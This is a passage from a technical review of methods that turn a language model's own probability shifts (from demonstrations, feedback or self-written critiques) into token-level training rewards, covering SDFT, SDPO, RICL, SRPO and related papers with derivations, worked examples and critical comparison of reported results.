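$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

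The reference policy cancels, leaving only a penalty for departing from $\pi^*$, so the best policy is the model we already had. The same happens with the endogenous reward if training includes the entropy bonus. A weaker penalty changes the policy only by strengthening its existing preferences. In the earlier example, halving the penalty raises the probability of selecting the colour from 0.73 to 0.88. If the model had preferred to buy at once, training would have strengthened that preference instead.

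Sharpening can still be useful. Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from a frozen copy of itself and no answer key. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024 to 10.7 on Minerva. The reward again gave less weight to later tokens, and this time the weight shrank by 5% per token. The first 45 tokens carry about 90% of the weight, and the 200th carries less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of the first, so the final answer in a long solution hardly affects the reward.

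The gain therefore probably comes more from steadier writing than from judging correctness. In the published example, the untrained model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short solution. Li, Xu and colleagues call these results initial and do not compare them with training on an answer checker. They argue that a second round would not improve the model further, and they warn that a model rewarding itself could amplify its own biases.

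Li, Vu and colleagues also train on a signal from existing checkpoints, but they compare two stages of supervised fine-tuning. A token's reward is its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through. The subtraction removes the bias towards short responses and rewards tokens that became more probable in the second half of training. In an example overtime calculation, they changed a pay multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit got a low reward, and most of the other tokens' rewards hardly changed.

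Using 100,000 demonstrations, they improved on the fine-tuned model for all four base models they tried, on four instruction-following tests. Their guarantee of improvement is much weaker, because it applies only if the measured gain exceeds $2H$ times the largest error in a token's reward. For a response of 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the gain would have to exceed 10.

None of these experiments used the rewards to train an agent that acts over many steps. Oh and colleagues used progress advantage only to score attempts, even in the WebShop test, where they trained a model with GRPO. A large model's log-ratios might be more useful for training a smaller model, which could learn preferences it does not already have. Li, Xu and colleagues propose this for the endogenous reward but have not tested it.

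## Self-distillation fine-tuning: a demonstration in the prompt as the source of reward

A model trained on its own log-ratio learns nothing new, because the reward contains only preferences that the model already has. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which avoids this problem by giving one copy of the model more information than the other. The teacher copy has an expert's demonstration in its prompt and the student copy does not. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

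### One model with two prompts

The training data pair each prompt $x$ with a demonstration $c$ of how an expert answered it. One training step works as follows:

1. The student writes a response $y$ after reading $x$ alone.
2. The teacher reads $x$ and $c$, followed by the instruction "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process". It then reads the student's response and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. It writes nothing itself.
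3. An update moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move 1–5% of the way towards the student's.

The last step lets the teacher improve along with the student. A frozen teacher gave worse results, and a teacher that always equalled the current student made training unstable.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to continue the expert's text, SDFT trains it to continue its own, so the method is on-policy. SDFT doesn't need a score for the response, although Shenfeld and colleagues used an answer key to select the demonstrations for one of their tasks.

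### A tool call, token by token

Suppose a user asks for waterproof sneakers under 90 dollars, and the model can call a search tool that takes a query and an optional price limit. The query is "waterproof sneakers" in the demonstration but only "sneakers" in the student's call, and both calls set the limit to 90. The probabilities in the table below are made up, and the table treats each entry as one token and leaves out punctuation.

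| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| sneakers | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
| max_price | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The log-ratios add up to −1.30, so the teacher assigns the whole call about 0.27 times the probability that the student does. The only negative log-ratio is on the word that should have been "waterproof", whereas an outcome reward would also have penalized the sensible price limit.

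The teacher also gives probabilities for tokens that the student did not write. If the student gave "waterproof" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.85, the word's log-ratio is 1.45. The update makes the word more likely even though it never appeared in the attempt.

### The reward behind the update

Shenfeld and colleagues derive these log-ratios as a reward. They start from the KL-penalised objective behind DPO, with the current policy $\pi_k$ as the reference. If $\pi^*_{k+1}$ is the policy that maximises this objective, the reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $\pi^*_{k+1}$ to $\pi_k$, plus a constant for each prompt. With only demonstrations to go on, both the reward and the improved policy $\pi^*_{k+1}$ are unknown. Shenfeld and colleagues fill the gap with what they call the in-context assumption, that a model which has just read a demonstration behaves approximately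 like the improved policy:

$$\pi^*_{k+1}(y\mid x) \approx \pi(y\mid x,c)$$

Dropping the constant and setting $\beta = 1$, which scales the reward and the penalty together, leaves

$$r(y,x,c) = \log\pi(y\mid x,c) - \log\pi_k(y\mid x)$$

The reward of a response is how much more probable it becomes when the model has seen the demonstration.

Now put this reward back into the objective. Writing $\pi_T$ for the teacher $\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)$,

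$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_k(y)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T\big)$$

The current policy cancels, so maximising the reward under the penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. The same cancellation made training on a model's own log-ratio pointless, but here the remaining policy is the teacher, which has extra information from the demonstration in its prompt.

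Shenfeld and colleagues make the same point with gradients. The policy gradient for this reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_k(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_k(y)\right] = -\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_T\big)$$

Differentiating the divergence also produces the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_k$, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. This equality holds without an explicit penalty, but only at the current policy, so the reward has to be recalculated after every update. Maximising a frozen reward without a penalty would eventually make the policy always write the response with the highest ratio, however strange.

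SDFT also simplifies the gradient. The exact gradient credits each token with the log-ratios of the tokens after it, since an early word changes what follows. SDFT uses only the log-ratio at the token's own position. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but the unbiased version they tried brought no measurable gain.

### Does a demonstration produce the optimal policy?

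The derivation holds only to the extent that the in-context assumption does. Shenfeld and colleagues break this assumption into two conditions. The teacher should earn about as much reward as the optimal policy, and it should stay about as close to the current policy as the optimal one does. If both conditions held exactly, the teacher would be the optimal policy, because the objective has a single maximum.

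Shenfeld and colleagues tested the first condition on ToolAlpaca, where the model reads tool descriptions and has to produce the right call for a request. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one in the prompt. But each demonstration contained the correct call for the same request, so a model could have scored 100% by copying it. They read 50 of the teacher's responses and found valid reasoning in all of them. This is some evidence against blind copying, though a model that has seen the answer can also write valid reasoning towards it. A demonstration for a different request would have been a harder test.

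Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, looked at copying more closely in mathematics. They put a worked solution in the prompt for problems that a Qwen3 model had failed in all of 12 attempts. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0% to 58.6%, while a solution to a different problem raised it only to 1.4%. Across three model sizes, the model's response closely reproduced the supplied solution in a third of the confirmed improvements and was self-contained in fewer than half.

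For the second condition, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far each model had moved from the original. The KL divergence was 0.68 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) for the teacher, which is the model with a demonstration in its prompt, and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. This is better evidence that the teacher does more than repeat the demonstration, because a teacher that repeated it word for word should be much further from the original. However, nobody knows the divergence of the optimal policy, so the result shows only that the teacher is closer to the original than one alternative, which is less than the assumption requires.

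The 100% also doesn't measure how well the teacher teaches, because it comes from responses the teacher wrote itself, whereas in training it only judges the student's. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) states: "A good privileged solver can be a bad teacher". Qiu and Agarwal found that their teachers often failed to recognise errors even when given the solution.

### Training used forward KL

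The reported results come from training with forward KL, the divergence from teacher to student, rather than with the objective in the derivation. Shenfeld and colleagues note that forward KL worked best in practice. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports that Shenfeld and colleagues later confirmed their experiments used it, computed token by token on the student's own responses.

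Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher, so they have the same target, but their updates can be very different. Suppose the student gives "waterproof" a probability of 0.001, "sneakers" 0.9 and all other words 0.099, while the teacher gives them 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05. Forward KL pushes up the logit of "waterproof" by the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.85. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so its push is only about 0.009, and the student has trouble learning tokens it almost never produces.

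Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, give a second reason. A demonstration makes the teacher more certain, and reverse KL tends to make the student more certain still. The next teacher is derived from that student, so the effect compounds. In their self-distillation runs on chemistry questions, reverse KL concentrated the model's probability on very few tokens. They argue that on-policy sampling and reverse KL are separate choices that the usual derivation links without justification.

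So the equivalence with reward maximisation explains where the method comes from, but it doesn't describe the updates that produced the published scores.

### Skills, facts and three tasks in a row

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, including tests of coding, knowledge and instruction following. The model averaged 65.5% on them before training.

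| New skill | Before training (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | SDFT (%) | General average after fine-tuning (%) | General average after SDFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

When one model learned the three skills in sequence, SDFT kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on a skill fell soon after training moved on. (The paper plots these results on a normalised scale and gives no raw scores.)

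The test of new knowledge used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen. The teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer. SDFT got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% for supervised fine-tuning and 91% for a model that could look up the correct article. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning scored 80%. SDFT's score for getting every detail right fell from 89% to 75% when the teacher's prompt contained only the article, and was lower still when it contained only the answer.

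SDFT can also use demonstrations that omit the reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on the medical questions. Fine-tuning on bare answers lowered its score to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. SDFT instead raised the score to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

The method depends on how well a model learns from its prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SDFT did worse than fine-tuning on the chemistry questions, but it did about 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. It also takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn a model that doesn't reason in writing into one that does. Some forgetting remains, and they did not test demonstrations from unreliable experts. Students also sometimes begin an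 answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this, though Shenfeld and colleagues call that fix a heuristic.

### Later comparisons with fine-tuning

Much of the forgetting in the fine-tuned models depends on the training settings. Shenfeld and colleagues had picked the settings that scored best on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues reran the tool-use experiment in November 2026 with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, fine-tuning's score on the new task fell only from 67.4% to 66.3%, while its general average rose from 54.3% to 63.5%. SDFT scored 67.4% on the new task and had a general average of 64.4%. With gentler settings, a fine-tuned model also learned chemistry and then tool use without forgetting the chemistry.

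When Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods for learning and retention together, the two were about equal on chemistry and tool use. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so even the 7-point lead in the original paper amounts to about seven tool calls. SDFT was clearly better on bar exam questions, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on general tests, while fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Both methods lowered the model's score on a jailbreak test, from 21.5% to between 10.7% and 18.0% in all six cases.

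*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for SDFT. Four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters usually forgot less with SDFT than with fine-tuning, but they learned less in 14 of 16 comparisons. With SDFT, one Llama model's tool-use score fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. On questions about recent news, all three models tested scored below 11% with SDFT and between 36% and 48% with fine-tuning.

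The news result doesn't necessarily contradict the 89% on natural disasters, because the teachers had different information. Zhu and colleagues gave their teacher a short answer and no article, which was the weakest of the three set-ups that Shenfeld and colleagues compared. Also, a student that has no information about an event writes wrong names and dates, so the teacher has to evaluate text that already contains errors.

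Zhu and colleagues' alternative keeps the teacher but runs both copies on the expert's response instead of the student's. Its average score was higher than fine-tuning's for all four models, so a teacher with a demonstration can help even without on-policy training. Forward KL mattered here too, as switching to reverse KL lowered one model's news score from 38% to 11%.

SDFT has had better results at restoring lost skills. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) tested it on a 9-billion-parameter model that had lost part of its science skill after learning four tasks in sequence. SDFT raised the model's science score from 59.8% to 75.1%, compared with 71.8% for fine-tuning.

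### A reward for resembling the demonstration

The log-ratio measures how much more likely a demonstration makes a response, so a correct response can get a negative reward. Suppose the student searches for "waterproof sneakers" 60% of the time and "rainproof sneakers" 30% of the time, and both queries find the right shoe equally well. After reading a demonstration that uses the first query, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.08. The first query then gets a reward of 0.41 and the second gets −1.32. StepAgent has the same problem with actions that differ harmlessly from the expert's.

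Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, prove that the best policy under an objective of this kind is the original policy tilted by the average of this log-ratio over demonstrations. RL with a correctness reward preserves the relative probabilities of two correct answers, but self-distillation can further favor the more common one if demonstrations tend to resemble it.

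In their main experiments, the demonstrations were the student's own correct answers to science questions. A Qwen3-8B model trained this way was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% with GRPO. But with 16 attempts per question, it found at least one correct answer for only 78.7% of questions, compared with 83.6% with GRPO. They also tried demonstrations from other models in a path-finding puzzle, and the students' solutions remained uniform no matter how varied the demonstrations were.

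Shenfeld and colleagues reported that SDFT stayed ahead of the original and fine-tuned models with up to 128 attempts per question, which they took as evidence of real learning. This comparison did not include RL, so the two findings can both be true.

Style can also dominate the signal. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) independently developed a nearly identical method, with a worked solution in the teacher's prompt. They found that the teacher's and student's predictions differed far more on a few stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones, and had to cap each token's contribution to the loss. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that the more information a teacher is given, the shorter and more confident its reasoning becomes, and warns that the student may lose useful expressions of doubt.

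### In what sense this is inverse reinforcement learning

Like IRL, SDFT starts with demonstrations and no reward, and its derivation contains a reward that would explain the improved behaviour. Many rewards fit the data, so classical IRL needs an extra rule to choose among them. SDFT instead relies on what the language model has already learned about what a demonstration implies.

But SDFT never searches for a reward, and it doesn't produce one that can be reused after training. With rePIRL, one could freeze the learned reward and use it to train a new policy on other problems. SDFT's log-ratio can't be used this way because it needs a demonstration for every prompt, so it can't score a task that no expert has done. It also shrinks to zero as the student comes to match the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues introduce the method as a way to avoid inferring an explicit reward. It is more accurate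 to call SDFT imitation learning with an IRL interpretation.

An advantage over StepAgent is that a teacher with a complete shopping trip in its prompt could evaluate the student's next click on any page, including pages that the expert never opened. It is unknown whether its evaluations of those pages would be any good, because none of Shenfeld and colleagues' tasks required a model to act, read the result and act again.

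## Turning written feedback and reflection into rewards

SDFT needs an expert's demonstration for every prompt. A failed attempt often produces useful text without an expert, such as an error message, a failed test or a critique that the model writes afterwards. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 put this text in the teacher's prompt in place of the demonstration and use the resulting change in the probabilities of the agent's actions as the reward. Like Reflexion, these methods use text to learn from failed attempts, but they do so by updating the model's weights.

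### SDPO: rescoring a failed attempt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) in the same month as SDFT. In one of their examples, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. SDPO handles the attempt as follows:

1. The student reads only the question and writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`.
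2. The feedback arrives: "Don't include n."
3. The teacher reads the question and the feedback and, as in SDFT, gives its own probabilities for every token of the original attempt.
4. The reward for a token $v$ at position $t$ is the log-ratio
$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v\mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x, y_{<t})}$$
where $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the attempt so far.
5. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

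As a made-up example, suppose the attempt has reached `range(1, n`. The student assigns a probability of 0.95 to "+", 0.04 to the closing bracket and 0.01 to everything else. Given the feedback, the teacher assigns them 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The reward is −1.56 for "+" and 2.93 for the bracket. With reverse KL as the loss, the update lowers the logit of "+" in proportion to 0.20 and raises that of the bracket in proportion to 0.17. The feedback barely changes the probability of the function's name, so its reward is near zero.

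Hübotter and colleagues use a symmetric variant of the KL divergence and slowly update the teacher's weights toward the student's, as in SDFT.

When an environment returns only a pass or a fail, SDPO gives the teacher a successful attempt at the same question, if the model has produced one. If the attempt being scored was itself successful, SDPO gives the teacher that same attempt as the correct solution. The attempt's rewards are then presumably positive almost everywhere, which is close to just reinforcing success.

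On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It needed a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. But the final test used the same 131 problems as training, with additional hidden unit tests, so it doesn't measure performance on new problems. Some of the gain comes from the information in the feedback rather than from token-level credit. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the rewards over each attempt, giving every token in it the same reward, SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less.

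They did hold out test questions in their experiments on four sciences and tool calls, where the environment reported only whether an answer was right or wrong. SDPO won seven of ten comparisons with GRPO and averaged 70.0% to GRPO's 66.8%. Most of that lead comes from one model on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Over the other nine comparisons, SDPO's average lead is about one point.

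Like SDFT, SDPO works better with models that learn well from their prompts. It had only a small lead with the weakest Qwen3 model and fell behind GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues leave agents that act over many steps to future work.

### RICL and RICOL: separate feedback for every step

For such agents, one comment on a whole attempt may be too general to help with any particular action. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (Wentse Chen, Jiayu Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces RICL, a method that generates feedback for each step. A second language model reads what happened from step $t$ to the end of the attempt, including any rewards, and writes advice for the state at step $t$. The policy then computes its action probabilities for that state without the advice ($\pi_0$) and with it ($\pi'$).

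Suppose the shopping agent on the sneaker page selects the colour with probability 0.3 and buys at once with probability 0.7. Advice to select the colour first changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios of the new probabilities to the old are 0.98 and −1.25. Advantages must average zero under the original policy, but these log-ratios average −0.58, so RICL adds 0.58 to both. With $\beta = 1$, the estimated advantages are 1.56 for selecting the colour and −0.67 for buying at once.

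Wentse Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem that, for any two policies, some reward function makes $\beta$ times the log-ratio proportional to the first policy's advantage. The printed version omits the added constant and can't be exactly true without it. With the constant, the theorem can be proved by taking 1.56 and −0.67 as the immediate rewards and computing rewards the same way in every other state. The original policy's expected total reward is then zero from any state, so each action's reward equals its advantage. The same proof works if the advice is harmful, so the theorem doesn't connect the inferred reward to the real task.

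The evidence for that connection is experimental. Wentse Chen and colleagues calculated the true advantages in a one-dimensional world where an agent fetches a key and then opens a door. RICL's estimates from 10 attempts were about as accurate as those from ordinary averaging of returns over about 1,000. But a language model has already learned that keys open doors, which must help a great deal here.

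RICOL uses these estimates to train the policy. It moves the policy towards a mixture of the two sets of probabilities,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi'(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance of selecting the colour rises from 30% to 57% instead of to 80%. These smaller steps limit the damage from bad advice. In a test with simple right-or-wrong comments on each action, RICOL still learned when only 70% of the comments were accurate.

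On four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RICOL needed about a tenth as many environment steps as a Qwen model of the same size trained with PPO. That count leaves out the calls to GPT-4o mini, which wrote the advice. The trained agents outperformed GPT-4o mini, so they did more than copy the adviser. But a second training stage used the environment's real rewards, so the final success rates don't measure the effect of the inferred reward alone. RICOL also has to list every possible action in a state, which works in a grid world but not when an agent can type any search query.

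### SRPO: advice from one attempt, scores for another

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) has the agent write its own advice. After an attempt, the model reads the record and the outcome, then writes two to five bullet points on what went wrong and what to do differently. The model acts as the teacher when this advice is added to the top of the original prompt. The student then makes a new attempt without the advice, and the teacher scores it. SDPO and RICL instead rescore the attempt that the feedback describes.

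The reward for each token is again a log-ratio, and subtracting the attempt's average gives the advantage. The advantages within an attempt therefore add up to zero, so SRPO can move credit between tokens but can't give a good attempt more total credit than a bad one.

With Qwen3-8B, SRPO reached a 64.7% success rate on WebShop. Asking the agent to retry without a reflection gave 54.2%, and telling the teacher only the outcome gave 56.8%, so the content of the reflection seems to matter. Two people rated 100 of the reflections and judged 68–74% effective and 8–10% harmful.

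The comparison with other methods calls for caution. The paper reports two different AIME 2024 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, 60.0% in one table and 45.0% in another. The WebShop results in the next table also suggest that the paper's GRPO baseline is weak.

### RetroAgent: reflection as a progress score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, also have the agent reflect after each attempt, but they don't use the change in its probabilities. The reflection produces a lesson and a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how much of the task the agent completed. The extra reward for the attempt is

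$$R_{\text{int}} = \max(0,\; \phi - \Phi)$$

where $\Phi$ is the best average success rate so far on the same task. If the agent finds the right sneaker but forgets the colour, the model might set $\phi = 0.75$. With $\Phi = 0.5$, the failed attempt earns 0.25. Once the agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts, the same partial success earns nothing.

This is an explicit reward under the definitions used here because the model outputs it as a number. Every step in an attempt gets the same reward, so it can rank failed attempts but can't identify which steps were good or bad. The lessons go into a memory, and the agent reads relevant ones in half of its training attempts and at test time.

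The stronger version of RetroAgent also trains the agent's ability to reflect. The agent earns a reward for correctly predicting whether an attempt succeeded, but nothing trains the progress score directly. As printed, the formula multiplies this reward by the attempt's reward, so correctly recognising a failure earns nothing if failures score zero.

| Method and model | WebShop success (%) | ALFWorld success (%) |
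|---|---|---|
| GRPO in the SRPO experiments, Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| SRPO, Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 76.8 |
| GRPO in the RetroAgent experiments, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 77.3 |
| RetroAgent, untrained reflection, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 91.7 |
| RetroAgent, trained reflection, Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3 | 95.6 |

Both methods beat the GRPO baseline from their own experiments by 12 to 18 points. But GRPO in the RetroAgent experiments scored higher than SRPO, even though it was used to train an older and slightly smaller model. SRPO's 64.7% is therefore weak evidence for its token rewards, although the comparison doesn't prove that SRPO is worse than GRPO, because the two groups' training set-ups differ.

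### When a log-ratio ranks actions by value

SDPO, RICL and SRPO all assume that an action is good if the feedback makes it more probable. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, describe a case in which this is provably right. Let $q_1(a\mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ among attempts that go on to succeed, and $q_0(a\mid s)$ its probability among those that go on to fail. Bayes' rule gives

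$$\log\frac{q_1(a\mid s)}{q_0(a\mid s)} = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}\mid s,a) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}\mid s)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The last term is the same for every action in the state, and the logit rises with the probability, so the log-ratio ranks actions by their chance of success.

Suppose the shopping agent, which selects the colour in 30% of attempts, succeeds in 90% of those attempts and in 20% of the rest, where it buys at once. It then succeeds in 41% of attempts overall. Selecting the colour occurs in 66% of the successes and 5% of the failures, which gives a log-ratio of 2.56. Buying at once occurs in 34% of the successes and 95% of the failures, which gives −1.02, so the better action has the higher score.

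The argument requires $q_1$ and $q_0$ to describe the successes and failures of the same policy. A model that has read a helpful comment may imitate the comment's wording or write shorter answers, rather than behave as it does in its own successful attempts. If the score compares a helpful comment with a misleading one, the two comments may also differ in length, format or the numbers they mention, and all of these affect the probabilities.

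Ranking actions correctly is also not quite enough. If three actions with values of 0, 1 and 2 receive scores of 0, 1 and 4, the order is right, but training will push too hard towards the third.

### A test in mathematics and one in biology

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether such scores track success. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematical problems and tested it on AIME 2025. For each attempt, a judge model read the problem, the reference solution and the attempt, then wrote one helpful comment and one plausible but wrong comment. A token's score was its log-probability after the helpful comment minus its log-probability after the wrong one.

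Averaged over an attempt, this score had an AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for progress advantage) of 0.505, so it separated right from wrong attempts no better than chance. An external judge given the same information picked the better of two attempts about 94% of the time, which suggests that the information was sufficient but the model's token probabilities didn't reflect it.

Nguyen and colleagues tried five ways of adding the token scores to the outcome reward in training, and all of them lowered accuracy, from 64.2% with the outcome reward alone to between 24.2% and 33.9%. AIME has just 30 problems, but every 95% interval for the loss starts at 17.9 points or higher.

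They got a very different result when they trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on biology questions and told the teacher only the correct answer. The AUC was 0.924 with the model's thinking mode off and 0.813 with it on. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.25% with thinking off and from 26.25% to 54.25% with it on. The paper's summary gives these gains as "26.8–28.0%", but they are percentage points; the relative gains are 85% and 107%.

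Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking whether a score tracks success before training on it. That is sensible, but two experiments can't show how well the check predicts the result of training, especially as they differ in model, subject, feedback and training loss. The biology test also lacks a comparison with outcome reward alone. In Hübotter and colleagues' biology experiments with the same model, GRPO reached 59.9% and SDPO 56.8%.

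The high AUC in biology may have a simple cause too. A teacher that knows the correct answer will give a high probability to the final token of any attempt that ends in that answer. This could separate right from wrong attempts without showing which reasoning steps were good.

The check can also reject a useful score. Multiplying the scores by a different positive number in each state keeps the ranking within every state but can change the order of the averages. A score can therefore fail for whole attempts and still work for single tokens, contrary to what Nguyen and colleagues argue. Failing the check is a reason to doubt a score, but not enough to discard it.

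### When a critique describes the attempt it scores

A critique written about an attempt has a further problem, which Nguyen and colleagues call self-reference. If the critique mentions a division by 4, that mention alone changes the probability of the attempt's tokens about dividing by 4. The score then partly measures how well the attempt matches the critique's description of it.

The paper gives an extreme example in which an agent chooses between two actions, the feedback names the chosen action, and the score is 1 if the action matches the feedback. Whichever action the agent chooses scores 1, so the score doesn't show which is better.

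Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove this self-reference effect by scoring each attempt with comments on a different attempt at the same problem. The AUC fell from 0.588 with comments on the same attempt to 0.512 with one type of comment on another attempt, and to 0.416 with a second type. The second type reached 0.587 when they compared only attempts at the same problem, so neither type gave a consistent result.

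Feedback is useful partly because it is specific to one attempt, so applying it to a fresh attempt also makes it less useful. In BabyAI, Wentse Chen and colleagues found that advice predicted an expert's actions 7.2% better when they applied it to the attempt it came from than when they applied it to a fresh one. SRPO avoids self-reference by scoring a fresh attempt, but its advice may concern a mistake that the new attempt doesn't contain.

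### Showing the teacher a critique instead of a solution

A reference solution avoids self-reference because it is the same for every attempt, but it doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) argue that finding the error is itself a reasoning problem, and that a teacher that only gives next-token probabilities has no chance to work through it.

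They tested this on logic puzzles and math problems, using failed attempts in which other models had marked the errors. For each attempt, they measured how much the teacher's predictions shifted just after the first error, compared with error-free parts of the same attempt. The score is in standard deviations of the shifts elsewhere, and zero means that the error made no difference.

| What the teacher reads | Shift at the error, across nine settings |
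|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Critique by the model itself | 0.13 to 0.54 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | 0.63 to 1.20 |

The critics had the same reference solution as the teacher, so the difference comes from writing the critique. Each critique quoted the faulty sentence and explained the error. The quotation mostly determined where the teacher reacted, while the explanation made the wrong continuation less likely. GPT-5.2's critiques also made the teacher more likely to continue with words such as "Wait" or "But".

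Small models are poor critics, however. GPT-5.2 pointed to within five sentences of a real error in 57–67% of attempts, but Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 18–21% of its own attempts. Maniparambil and colleagues have so far trained only on small sets of puzzles, the largest with 320. On these puzzles, training with critiques led to higher accuracy than training with GRPO or a reference solution, and the model's own critiques produced most of the gain that GPT-5.2's did. All the critics had access to a correct solution, which an agent in a new environment would not have.

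The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports further evidence from an experiment by Kara and Ersoy, in which a critique aligned with the steps of the attempt beat a reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11.

It is less clear what the teacher should see besides the critique. In SDPO's coding experiments, the student reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only the environment's output, 42.6% when it saw only a successful attempt by the same model, and 48.3% when it saw both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, made the teacher stick to the failed approach, and made the student's answers less varied.

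*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) keeps the reference solution but addresses another weakness, the teacher's sensitivity to the solution's order and phrasing. Replacing one valid solution with another can therefore change the teacher's predictions substantially. The method shows the teacher several partial versions of the solution and averages its predictions, which improved results in mathematics and science.

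*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found that much of the improvement from self-distillation can occur even when the teacher sees no reference solution. The solution's content still matters, since unrelated solutions sometimes reduced accuracy. But an experiment can't show that the feedback assigned credit correctly unless it includes a control in which the teacher sees no solution. Gains that don't depend on the solution may explain why SDPO improved on science questions when the teacher saw a correct solution, even though seeing one hardly helped to locate errors in Maniparambil and colleagues' tests.

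### Keeping the outcome reward in charge

Another remedy is to combine the token scores with the outcome reward, so that an unreliable teacher does less harm. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted average of the SDPO and GRPO advantages. This helped the small Qwen3-0.6B, whose own token scores are less reliable, and slightly hurt Qwen3-8B.

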